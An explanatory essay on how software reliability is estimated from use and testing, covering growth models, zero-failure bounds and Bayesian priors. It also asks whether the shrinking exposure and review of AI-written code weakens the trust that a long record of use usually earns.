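# How Software Earns Trust in Use, and Whether AI-Written Code Earns It Differently

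## What does it mean for software to earn trust by running?

Software reliability is the probability that a program runs without failing for a stated period in a stated environment. Engineers and statisticians have modelled it since the early 1970s, and regulators who license nuclear plants and aircraft ask for a numerical estimate of it. Most people judge it less formally. A company choosing a database will usually prefer one that thousands of companies have run for fifteen years, even if nobody on its staff has read the source code, because a serious bug would probably have harmed somebody by now.

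That inference is reasonable, and statistics can make parts of it precise. But it depends on assumptions about how programmers make mistakes and how often code changes, and those assumptions date from when people wrote all the code. AI systems now write most of the new code at several large technology companies. Whether a good record means as much for that code depends on what a record measures.

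### Faults and failures

A fault is a mistake in the code. A failure happens when something triggers a fault and the running program does the wrong thing. Programmers call both "bugs", but the difference matters because a program can contain hundreds of faults and rarely fail, or contain one fault and fail every hour.

A latent fault is a fault that nobody has discovered yet. The number of faults discovered in a program depends on how many it contains and on who has used it, how much and for what. The defect discovery curve, which plots discoveries against time, can therefore flatten because few faults remain or because nobody is using the program in ways that would trigger the rest.

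Physical parts fail because their material degrades, but software has no material, so a line of code is the same in its tenth year of service as on its first day. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, called software "pure design" and traced every failure to a design fault, and every design fault to a human intellectual failure. The claim about human failure needs amending when a machine writes the code.

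Software fails predictably in the sense that a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault, as Littlewood (2000) points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. This can be hard to see in practice, because some failures depend on what other programs on the same computer are doing at that moment. In any case, the timing of the next failure is uncertain, because nobody knows which inputs trigger the remaining faults or which inputs users will supply next. Engineers therefore need probabilities for software just as they do for bearings, although software does not wear out.

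### One fault, three customers

Suppose a small billing program works out when an annual subscription renews by adding one to the year and leaving the month and day alone. For 3 March 2026 it gives 3 March 2027, which is right. For 29 February 2028 it gives 29 February 2029, which does not exist, and the program crashes.

Suppose a chain of gyms installs the program on 1 March 2024 and signs up 200 members a day. Over the next 1,460 days, the program produces 292,000 correct renewal dates and no failures. On 29 February 2028, all 200 sign-ups fail, even though the program hasn't changed.

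An insurer buys the same program to process an archive of old policies, whose start dates are spread evenly over several decades. About one start date in 1,461 is 29 February. If the insurer processes 1,000 policies a day in random order, it can expect a failure about every day and a half, and has less than a 1% chance of getting through the first week without one.

A third customer starts every subscription on the first of the month. They could run the program for a century without seeing it fail, even though the fault is still there.

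Three terms describe the differences. Exposure is how much the code has been used, in tests or in real use, measured in hours, requests, sessions or, here, dates processed. The operational profile is the mix of inputs and conditions that occur in real use, with the frequency of each. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, which is zero for the third customer and 1 in 1,461 dates for the insurer.

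The gyms' failure rate, averaged over the full four-year cycle, is also 1 in 1,461. Yet they had 292,000 successes in a row, because for four years no sign-up fell on a date that triggers the fault, while the insurer could barely run the same program for a few days. Each of the insurer's policies is a new chance of hitting the fault, whereas the gyms' 200 sign-ups on an ordinary Tuesday all carry the same date, so together they test the program's calendar about as well as a single sign-up would.

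A claim that a program is reliable is incomplete unless it specifies the environment in which the program runs. Littlewood notes that an operating system's reliability can differ greatly from one site to another, and that no technique available in 2000 could predict a program's reliability in one environment from its test results in another.

The number of users matters as well as the number of years. Littlewood reprints figures that Adams published in 1984 on faults in nine large IBM products. In each product, roughly a third of the faults were of the rarest class, each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. One customer would almost certainly never find such a fault, but five thousand customers with similar workloads would together run into it about once a year. The intuition about the old database is sound to the extent that it relies on wide use.

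### What running adds to reading and testing

A reviewer who knows about leap years could find the billing fault in a minute, years before the gyms did and before any member was turned away at the desk. Reading code is often a quicker way to find a particular fault than running it, and it doesn't harm users. But the reviewer can't tell from the code how often the fault will occur. That depends on the customers, whose dates might include 29 February one time in 1,461 or never.

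Reading code also depends on the reader thinking of the right question. A brief test has the same weakness, particularly if a programmer who forgot about leap years also chose the test dates. Real users will supply some inputs that nobody on the project imagined. Littlewood therefore argues that the only direct way to measure reliability is to watch the system run in its operational environment, or under tests whose inputs are statistically representative of it. In 1996, Littlewood surveyed methods that score the code itself and found that they had a poor record. The proposed complexity measures mostly measured size, and nobody had established a useful relationship between them and dependability.

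The limits of what running software can demonstrate have already changed what engineers require of it. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency was originally required to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Because of doubts that anybody could demonstrate that figure, analysts re-examined the safety case for the whole reactor and found that once in 1,000 would be enough. Civil aircraft don't have that leeway, and their flight-control software must fail less than once per billion hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft.

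### Three things people call AI-written code

None of this depends on who wrote the code. A program that mishandles leap years will crash on the same day whether a human or an AI wrote it. AI-written code could differ in the number and kind of faults it contains (a question for the later comparison of human and AI code), how closely anyone read it before release, and how much use it gets before something replaces it. The last two depend heavily on how people used the AI, and "AI-written" covers three different practices.

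The oldest form of AI-written code is the accepted completion. As a programmer types, a tool proposes the next few lines, and the programmer accepts or rejects them. Copying a snippet from a chatbot is much the same. In both cases, a person decides what the program should do and how its parts fit together, and at least glances at every line before adding it.

Agent-authored changes to a human codebase are a separate case. An agent here is an AI model that can edit files and run programs by itself. Given a task, it changes the existing code, runs the tests and submits the result for approval, usually as a "pull request", a bundle of proposed changes that a reviewer can accept or send back. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a case from April 2026 in which the company's model Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated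 that a person would have needed four years. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described a team on Google's Chrome browser that expects AI models to help it finish two years of restructuring in three months.

Chrome has a huge record of use, but it is not clear how much of that record applies to the restructured code. Littlewood's conservative rule for safety-critical software is to treat a program as new after any fix and count only the failure-free running since then, because a bad fix can do unlimited damage and the earlier record contains no information about it. Few ordinary software teams have ever followed so strict a rule, but the risk it guards against grows with the number of changes, and agents make many changes.

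AI agents also build whole programs, producing the design, the code and often the tests. These programs have no older code underneath and no users who have already hit the worst problems, and possibly no person has read any part of them. Many are throwaway scripts, which matter little because they run once, but some go into service, starting with zero exposure.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, using the staggered dates at which firms adopted coding assistants and coding agents to isolate the effects of each. Both raised productivity, but with agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. The agents' code may have been worse, or reviewers may only have looked harder at code no colleague wrote. Either way, human checking, which takes almost no extra effort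 with completions, becomes scarce with agents.

### How much new code AI writes

Anthropic provides the most carefully defined company figure. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers this conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include files generated by other software. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code.

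That choice of what to count can change the answer a lot. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that an earlier prediction of 90% had come true, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote closer to 50% of merged lines on average across the company. It considered a figure closer to 90% plausible only if every script that was at all useful was included. Merged lines matter most for questions about reliability because they are the ones that keep running.

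Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. According to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), the share was 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025. Engineers approve the code before it goes in. Computer Weekly quotes Alphabet's finance chief as saying, on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, that "coding agents" wrote about 50% of the company's code. That is so close to the fall figure for all AI-generated code that the two are probably the same measurement. If so, Google's published numbers do not separate code completions from code written by agents.

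Some individuals have gone further than their employers. Fortune (2026) reports a public post in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic said he had submitted 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude. Over an eight-hour day, 27 pull requests is about one every 18 minutes, which leaves little time to read each one.

Outside the AI companies, the share is lower and the measurement is weaker. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. On average, they estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. "Significantly assisted" is a much looser test than authorship. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites Sonar's figure alongside Google's and notes that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured.

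*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) tried to measure AI use without relying on self-reports. Researchers took Python functions from 2018, before capable AI models existed, had one language model describe each function in English, and had another write code from the description. They trained a classifier on the matched human and AI versions, then ran it on public code from the code-hosting site GitHub. The classifier attributed 28% of the most experienced developers' code to AI, compared with 41% for programmers new to the site. These estimates cover only Python code on GitHub and date from before agents were common, so they are better read as a lower bound for today than as current figures.

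The volume of code has grown as its authorship has changed. GitHub received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic reports, it was receiving 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year. AI isn't responsible for all of that increase, and a commit can be as small as a punctuation fix. But people are surely not using software fourteen times as much as they did a year earlier, so the average new change gets much less use through which its faults could be found.

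## How do reliability growth models turn past failures into a forecast?

When a program fails in testing, a programmer finds and fixes the fault, and testing continues. If the fixes work, failures become rarer. A reliability growth model is a formula for how quickly this happens. Engineers fit it to the failures they have seen so far, then use it to predict how many faults remain and how often the program will fail.

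Researchers have published many of these formulas, but the basic ones appeared between 1972 and 1984. They differ mainly in what they assume about undiscovered faults.

### Equal faults, equal improvements

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest models in 1972. It describes a program that starts with N faults, each of which adds the same amount, φ, to the failure rate. Every failure exposes one fault, and a programmer removes it at once without adding another. The failure rate therefore starts at Nφ, drops to (N − 1)φ after the first fix, and so on. While testers wait for failure number i, the rate is

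λᵢ = φ(N − i + 1)

and the average wait is 1/λᵢ. Actual waits vary randomly around that average.

Suppose a program has 120 faults and each one causes a failure about once in 20 weeks of testing, so φ is 0.05 per week. At first the program fails six times a week, or once every 28 hours. After 76 fixes, 44 faults remain and the program fails 2.2 times a week. When only one fault is left, testers wait an average of 20 more weeks for it to cause a failure.

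In practice, nobody knows N or φ. The usual way to estimate them, maximum likelihood, picks the values that would make the observed waits most probable. Littlewood and Sofer tried this in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, using failure records that John Musa of Bell Labs had collected. For one program, the estimate of N equalled the number of faults already fixed at every failure from the 25th to the 38th, which implied that no faults remained even though the program kept failing. For another program, the estimate of N was infinite for the first 150 failures.

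In this model, a graph of the failure rate against the number of fixes is a straight line that reaches zero at N. All the data lie toward the left, so an engineer has to extend the line a long way to find N, and a small error in the slope becomes a large error in N. Littlewood and Sofer thought the resulting estimates of remaining faults were too erratic to be of practical use. An engineer can estimate the current failure rate more reliably, because it lies at the edge of the data.

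### From single failures to a discovery curve

In 1979, Goel and Okumoto replaced the individual steps with a smooth curve. Let a be the total number of faults and m(t) the number that testers can expect to have found by time t. On average, a − m(t) faults remain. If each of them has the same chance, b, of turning up per unit of time, the rate of discovery is

dm/dt = b(a − m(t))

The stock of remaining faults shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, just as a radioactive sample does, so it decays exponentially: a − m(t) = ae^(−bt). Rearranging gives the defect discovery curve

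m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

and a discovery rate of abe^(−bt). Because every failure leads to a fix, this is also the failure rate.

With the same 120 faults and b = 0.05 per week, bt is 1 after 20 weeks and e^(−1) is 0.368, so testers have found about 76 faults, 44 remain, and they are finding new ones at 2.2 a week. After 40 weeks they have found about 104, and the rate is down to 0.8 a week. To reach a rate of one new fault every ten weeks, the company has to test for about 82 weeks.

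These figures are averages. In the model, the number of faults that testers find in any period follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The curve predicts 28 discoveries between weeks 20 and 40, but the actual number could be 10 higher or lower, even if the engineer knew a and b exactly.

Some projects find few faults in the first weeks of testing. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, describes work at the computer maker Tandem and gives two possible reasons. The earliest tests may repeat ones that the developers have already run, or faults in some other product may stop testers from reaching the one they are supposed to be testing. The S-shaped model allows for a slow start:

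m(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt))

This curve results if each fault goes through two random waits in a row instead of one. For instance, somebody must first see the failure and then isolate its cause. The discovery rate, ab²te^(−bt), starts at zero, peaks at t = 1/b and then declines.

With 120 faults and b = 0.05, the discovery rate peaks at week 20, when testers are finding 2.2 faults a week. The Goel-Okumoto model gives the same rate for that week. But on this curve testers have found only 32 faults by then, and 88 remain, twice as many as remain on the Goel-Okumoto curve. An engineer who knows only how many faults turned up this week cannot tell which curve the project is following.

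Musa and Okumoto's model of 1984 drops the idea that every fix helps equally. Each discovery lowers the failure rate by a fixed percentage of its current value, so early fixes help more than late ones. If the rate starts at λ₀, then after m discoveries it is λ₀e^(−θm), where θ sets the size of the percentage. This gives

dm/dt = λ₀e^(−θm)

Moving the exponential to the left-hand side and integrating gives (e^(θm) − 1)/θ = λ₀t, and therefore

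m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt)

A logarithm never levels off, so this model sets no limit on the total number of faults. Wood concedes that software cannot literally contain infinitely many faults, but says the assumption may be close enough because someone will rewrite the code before users find all its faults.

The choice between these curves greatly affects the forecast but is hard to make from the data. A Musa-Okumoto curve that starts at six failures a week, with θ set to 0.0112, passes through 76 faults at week 20, as the Goel-Okumoto curve does. At week 10 the two are about one fault apart. Random variation would hide such small differences, so 20 weeks of testing could not show which forecast to believe. By week 40, however, the Musa-Okumoto curve has reached 117 faults, compared with 104 for the Goel-Okumoto curve, and is still rising by 1.6 a week, twice as fast as the other. By week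 100 it has reached 182, while the Goel-Okumoto curve has flattened out at 119.

### Why large faults go first

Faults in real programs differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Suppose a program has two faults, one that causes a failure every week on average and another that causes one every 100 weeks. After ten weeks of testing, the first fault is almost certainly gone, but the second has a 90% chance of still being there. Fixing the first removes about 99% of the original failure rate, while removing the last 1% could take testers years.

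Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show the effect in test data from a command and control system. They used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure at several points during the test. Both times below are in the same units of execution time, which counts only time the program spends running.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
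|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Test time therefore rose from 22 times the mean time to failure to about 70 times. Littlewood and Strigini report the same pattern consistently in other data, and they do not attribute it to the models. As a program improves, failures arrive more slowly and each fix lowers the failure rate by less, so an hour of testing brings less information and less improvement, whichever model is used.

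The branching structure of programs is another reason to expect a wide spread of fault sizes. A program usually has to pass through a series of branches to reach a faulty line, and how often the line runs depends on the product of the probabilities of taking each branch. Products of many independent factors tend toward a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, tested this on a program of more than 10,000 lines, written for the European Space Agency, whose known faults they could put back. They measured how often 28 of these faults caused failures on randomly generated inputs, and the spread was close to what they had predicted.

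They also cite estimates for seven software products from IBM and the computer maker Stratus, where the logarithm of a fault's failure rate had a standard deviation between about 2.6 and 3.5. With a standard deviation of 3, a fault one standard deviation above the middle of the range causes failures about 400 times as often as one that is one standard deviation below it.

This explains a bias that Littlewood and Sofer found in the Jelinski-Moranda model. In almost every data set they analysed, the model overestimated how reliable the program would be. If early fixes remove large faults and later fixes remove small ones, the failure rate drops steeply at first and then flattens. A straight line fitted to the early drop reaches zero much too soon. Littlewood and Sofer's modified version, which used Bayesian statistics but still treated all faults as equal, did better on all the data sets but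 was usually still too optimistic.

### A worst-case bound

All the models so far need a record of failures. In *A conservative theory for long term reliability growth prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield derived a limit that requires only the initial number of faults and the exposure since then. It holds for any mixture of large and small faults. They repeated the argument in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002), starting with a single fault.

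Suppose the fault causes failures at a rate λ. The probability that it gets through an exposure t without causing any is e^(−λt). If it does, it stays in the program and keeps adding λ to the failure rate. If it doesn't, a programmer has fixed it and it adds nothing. Its expected contribution after exposure t is therefore

λe^(−λt)

This is tiny when λ is very large, because the fault has almost certainly gone. It is also tiny when λ is very small, because the fault hardly ever does anything. The worst case is somewhere in between. The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λt)e^(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. Substituting that value back in shows that no single fault can contribute more than 1/(et) on average, where e is about 2.718. For N faults, the expected failure rate can't exceed

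N/(et)

For a program with 120 faults and 20 weeks of testing, the bound is 120/(2.718 × 20), or 2.2 failures a week. The Goel-Okumoto figure is the same because each fault in that example causes a failure once in 20 weeks, which is the worst possible rate for a 20-week test. By week 40, the bound is 1.1 failures a week and the Goel-Okumoto rate is 0.8.

Halving the bound takes twice as much running time. For a program with a single fault of unknown size, lowering the bound to the aviation standard of one failure per billion hours would take 368 million hours, or about 42,000 years. The bound also limits only the average failure rate, so an individual program can exceed it. A fault of the worst size has a 37% chance of surviving, and if it survives, the actual failure rate is 2.7 times the bound. With many faults, these differences mostly even out.

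Programmers don't always find the cause of a failure the first time. If each fault has to cause d failures before somebody fixes it, the bound becomes Nd/(et), so the bound is three times as high for a team that needs three failures to diagnose each fault.

A bigger difficulty is knowing N. Bloomfield and Guerra (2002), in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, estimated it by treating each stage of development as a barrier that lets some faults through. The industry detection rates they collected include 70–90% for code review and 60–90% for testing. If programmers make 100 coding mistakes and these are the only two barriers, between 1 and 12 faults survive. But in a real safety-critical project they examined, code and design reviews caught at most about 30% of the faults that reached them, and testing caught less than half. At those rates, more than 35 of the 100 would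 survive. A bound that is conservative for a given N offers little protection if the estimate of N is several times too low.

When N is right, the bound tends to be pessimistic. Bloomfield and Guerra say it is often too pessimistic by a factor of 3 to 10, and sometimes by far more. Assuming that fault sizes follow a log-normal distribution lowers the bound but requires estimating one more number. If the logarithms of the fault sizes have a standard deviation of 3, the bound falls to roughly a third of its original value.

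### Assumptions behind the forecasts

The constants in these formulas, such as φ and b, describe how often faults cause failures during testing. They apply to customers only if test use resembles real use. For example, the insurer could not have predicted its own failures from the gyms' record with the billing program. At Tandem, Wood found that customers ran too many different configurations for testers to imitate. The faults customers discovered tended to need unusual conditions, such as a very large system running continuously for months. Wood also points out that old tests become less useful because programmers have already fixed the faults they can reveal.

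The basic models also assume that fixes work. Wood reports that repairs do introduce new faults, and that testers are less likely to catch them because they retest a repair less thoroughly than they tested the original. Tian (2023) notes in *Software Reliability and Safety* that in practice programmers only have to remove faults faster than they add them. A model needs only one extra constant to allow for a fix that does nothing. Littlewood and Strigini say that a fix that creates a new fault seems much harder to model, and that researchers had done little work on the problem.

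Apart from the fixes, the program is supposed to stay the same. According to Tian's notes, the models generally assume a "waterfall" process, in which a team finishes writing the program before it starts system testing. If programmers add features halfway through, they add faults too, and the curve bends upward again. Wood describes a correction in which an engineer fits one curve to the data from before the addition and another to the data from after, then adjusts the failure times to what they would have been if the new code had been there from the beginning. This can work for one large addition on a known date, but it is much harder when code changes every day, as it does when AI agents write much of it.

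The t in the formulas must measure the amount of testing done. Calendar time works only if testers put in a steady effort, which they did not at Tandem. For one release, a Goel-Okumoto curve fitted against calendar weeks produced no estimate until week 15. It then predicted 457 total faults, but the prediction fell to 178, 125, 101 and 85 over the next four weeks. When Wood used hours of execution time instead, the predictions for the same five weeks stayed between 48 and 52. The actual total, including the first year of customer use, was 51. Counting test cases also worked poorly, because some test suites at Tandem ran 100 tests in an hour, while some single tests took a day.

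### How the forecasts turned out

Wood's study is unusually useful because it compares predictions made at the end of testing with what happened after release. It covers parts of four software releases and counts only faults serious enough to need a fix soon. To keep the data confidential, Wood rescaled the figures, setting the number of faults that testers found in Release 1 to 100. All the predictions come from the Goel-Okumoto model.

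| Release | Found by testers | Predicted to remain | Found in the year after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 combined | 181 | 33 | 28 |

Three of the four predictions were very close. The exception was Release 2, though its code may not have been any better than the model predicted. It was a preliminary version that very few customers used, so many of its faults had little chance to cause a failure. Release 3 was very similar and followed soon afterward, and when Wood treated the two as a single release with an addition partway through, the prediction was much closer.

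The forecasts succeeded overall partly because of Wood's judgement. Besides combining two releases, Wood added test hours from other groups for Release 4. Wood says the reasons for these adjustments were already visible during testing, but that no single method suited every release. The forecasts were also uncertain, with 90% confidence intervals often more than twice as wide as the predicted number of remaining faults, and they took time to settle. Halfway through the 20-week test of Release 1, the model predicted 98 faults in total, but testers alone went on to find 100.

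Wood also tried eight other models on Release 1, where testers and users together found 134 faults. At the end of testing, the Goel-Okumoto model predicted 133. The S-shaped version predicted 102, and the Musa-Okumoto curve, which Wood had to cut off at an arbitrary point because it has no finite total, gave 160. The Pareto model makes the more realistic assumption that faults differ in size, but it gave the worst forecast, 462. It may still have been right about the code, because a program can contain hundreds of faults so small that a year of use reveals almost none of them. Wood's test measures how well a model predicts the number of faults people will soon find, which a company needs to know to plan its support staff, but it can't show how many faults exist.

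Few of the later models have had a comparable test. Nafreen and Fiondella, in *Software Reliability Models with Bathtub-shaped Fault Detection*, complain that researchers keep proposing more complicated formulas without properly checking how well they predict. Their family of models assumes that the detection rate falls, levels off and then rises as testers come to understand the code. They report that these models beat the older formulas, but in one of their main examples they fitted the models to 17 weeks of data and predicted only the remaining two weeks.

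Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025), in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, ran a much broader comparison. They took fault records from 60 projects, hid the second half of each and tried to predict it in two ways. The traditional forecast used whichever of six standard curves best fitted the first half, and the other used a neural network. The neural network did better on 38 projects and worse on 21, with one tie. Its median error was 11.9%, compared with 15.5% for the curves.

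The researchers trained the network on artificial discovery curves that they generated from four traditional formulas, including Goel-Okumoto and the S-shaped model. The network also did better than a similar one trained on real projects. So deep learning here serves mainly as a better way to fit the old curves to a short record, rather than as a replacement for them.

An error of 12% is also less impressive than it sounds, because it is a percentage of the cumulative count, which includes many faults that testers had already found when the forecast began. In the Goel-Okumoto example, an engineer who has seen 76 faults by week 20 forecasts the total at week 40, which will be about 104. A 12% error in that total is about 12 faults, and only 28 faults are found between those weeks.

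The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of how the US military develops reliable systems, is much more critical of these models than Wood. It concludes that they have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software still in development. The main reason it gives is that fixes sometimes add faults, so reliability can fall as well as rise. Another is that reliability varies with how the software is used. These conclusions are compatible with Wood's results, because Tandem had a dedicated test group, detailed records of execution time and releases that were nearly finished, whereas the Council was considering systems that contractors were still building. The Council suggests paying more attention to measurements of the code and its history, such as how much of it has changed recently.

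The Council also points out that many teams now write automated tests and keep working until the program passes all of them. There may then be no failures left to record, so a growth model has no data to fit. An engineer then has to estimate reliability from how much the program has run without failing.

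## How much does a long run without failure prove?

A program that has never failed may still have a failure rate above zero. One that fails on average once in a million requests will almost always get through its first thousand without failing. But a long run without failure makes high failure rates implausible, and a short calculation shows how high the rate could still plausibly be.

### The arithmetic of zero failures

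Take software that acts only on demand, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Let p be the probability that it fails on any one demand. If each demand is an independent draw from the operational profile, the probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run this long would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

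p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 demands without failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the program fails less than once in 1,000 demands. For 99% confidence, the engineer needs 4,603 demands without failure, or 4,602 using a Bayesian version of the calculation. For software that runs continuously, t hours without failure give an upper bound of 3/t failures per hour at 95% confidence and 4.6/t at 99%.

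*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a reactor whose owner offered the regulator a test in which the shutdown software had to handle all 5,000 realistic emergencies generated by a simulator. This method can support a target of one failure in 1,000 emergencies, and tests on the Sizewell B software eventually supported that target.

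The formula doesn't depend on the program's size, its design or who wrote it, but it does require representative, independent demands. The gyms' 292,000 successes with the billing program would put the bound at one failure in 97,000, but their true rate was one in 1,461. Counting each day's sign-ups as a single trial leaves 1,460 trials and a bound of one in 487. That is consistent with the true rate, although consecutive dates aren't a random sample either.

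### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

To show with 95% confidence that flight-control software fails catastrophically less than once per billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, puts the combined flying time of the world's civil jets at 50 million hours a year. Even if all of them ran the same software and nobody changed it, the demonstration would take 60 years. The result would also come too late, because the regulator has to decide before passengers board.

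Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies because the equipment is so expensive.

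Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If each test takes a tenth of a second, software that receives one input a day could be tested on those 1.1 million years of inputs in 16 months. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so the same tests would save no time. Testers also have to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program.

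Bishop says that realistic testing can usually show a rate of about one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 hours. If every aircraft had 100 critical systems that each failed catastrophically once in 10,000 hours, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. There were actually about 40 airliner accidents, from all causes. Aviation software is therefore far more reliable than anyone could have shown by testing it beforehand.

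Bishop's explanation is that a fault can do only limited harm before somebody removes it. Suppose an aircraft system has one dangerous fault, and engineers have a 10% chance of fixing it after each failure. The system will then fail ten times on average before they fix it. If one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident, the expected number of accidents over the fleet's lifetime is 0.01, whatever the failure rate, provided the fleet stays on the ground during each attempted fix. If the fleet keeps flying and each attempt takes three months, the expected number roughly doubles.

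The average over five years of sales is 1.3 accidents per billion hours, close to the aviation target. But the result depends on an assumed number of dangerous faults, and Bishop acknowledges that the earliest passengers could face a higher risk than later ones. Regulators did not accept the argument.

### What the assessor believed beforehand

An operator can use a Bayesian calculation to estimate how likely the software is to run for the next year without failing, which an upper bound on the failure rate doesn't provide. The calculation requires a prior, a set of weights for how plausible the assessor found each possible failure rate before seeing the software run.

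One way to represent ignorance is to give every failure rate λ the same weight. After t₀ hours without failure, high rates look less plausible, and the weight on each λ becomes t₀e^(−λt₀). A program with rate λ survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over the weights gives

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, a 91% chance of lasting another 100, and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an assessor with no prior knowledge of the program must observe a billion failure-free hours before giving it an even chance of a billion more.

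An assessor who already has good reason to trust the program can do better. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance of surviving another t hours is

(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)

The assessor's prior belief counts as b hours of failure-free running. Suppose the assessor needs to show an even chance that the software will run for another million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000. Then b has to be 999,000, which means the assessor must have had nearly all of the final confidence before the test began.

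Littlewood and Strigini show that a developer's methods and previous successes do little to justify a strong prior, though developers often cite them. If a method has succeeded on all n previous projects, an assessor who started out ignorant should give the next project a chance of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 92%, which leaves far too much doubt for an aircraft. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are. AI makes this harder because a company may replace its coding model within months, and it isn't obvious how much of the old model's record applies to the new one.

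### Assuming the least favourable prior

Few experts can say how plausible they find every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only one statement from the expert, such as "I am 99% confident that this program fails less than once in 2,000 demands." The calculation then uses the prior that gives the worst result among those consistent with that statement.

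Before any testing, the worst case puts a 99% probability on a failure rate of exactly one in 2,000 and a 1% probability on a program that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 = 0.0105

or about one in 95. Almost all of it comes from the 1% of doubt.

If the program handles 50 demands without failing, it can't be one that always fails. The worst case is now a program that fails about once in 50 demands, often enough to matter but rarely enough to have a fair chance of passing all 50. The worst-case bound for a single fault in the previous section rests on the same tradeoff. With this new worst case, the chance of failure on the next demand falls to 0.000573, or about one in 1,750.

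That is a large improvement for 50 demands. An assessor who gave every value of p the same weight would still put the chance of failure at one in 52. The difference comes from the expert's initial 99% confidence. The method is conservative about everything except that figure, so its answer is wrong if the expert should have said 90%.

More testing can't bring this bound below one in 2,000, because the worst prior puts all of the favourable 99% at that value. The expert can remove this limit by also stating some probability that the program has no faults. A long enough run without failure will then push the bound as low as required. Bishop and colleagues think that, at least for a simple program with some formal verification, experts would be more comfortable defending such a belief than a claim that a complex program has a tiny but non-zero failure rate.

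Researchers have since extended the method to other kinds of partial knowledge. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the method's results approach those of an ordinary Bayesian calculation as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

### How much more running after a failure?

Suppose the reactor software has to handle 4,602 demands in a row, but it fails on number 1,000 and programmers fix the fault. The regulator in Littlewood and Wright's case proposed the strict rule described earlier, under which the repaired program counts as new and has to pass the full original test.

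Littlewood and Wright show that this rule can be too lenient. An early failure is evidence that the developers did poor work or that the problem is hard, and starting again discards that evidence. Unlimited retries also let a program pass by luck. A program with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing each time, so it will pass eventually even if nobody improves it.

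They calculated how much more testing an assessor should require, assuming the assessor starts with no knowledge of p and counts every demand and failure so far. For 99% confidence that p is below one in 1,000, the program needs 4,602 demands with no failures, 6,635 with one failure or 8,402 with two. The second column below subtracts the demands already run from these totals.

| First failure on demand | Further demands needed to bound p | Further demands needed to predict the next 46 |
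|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

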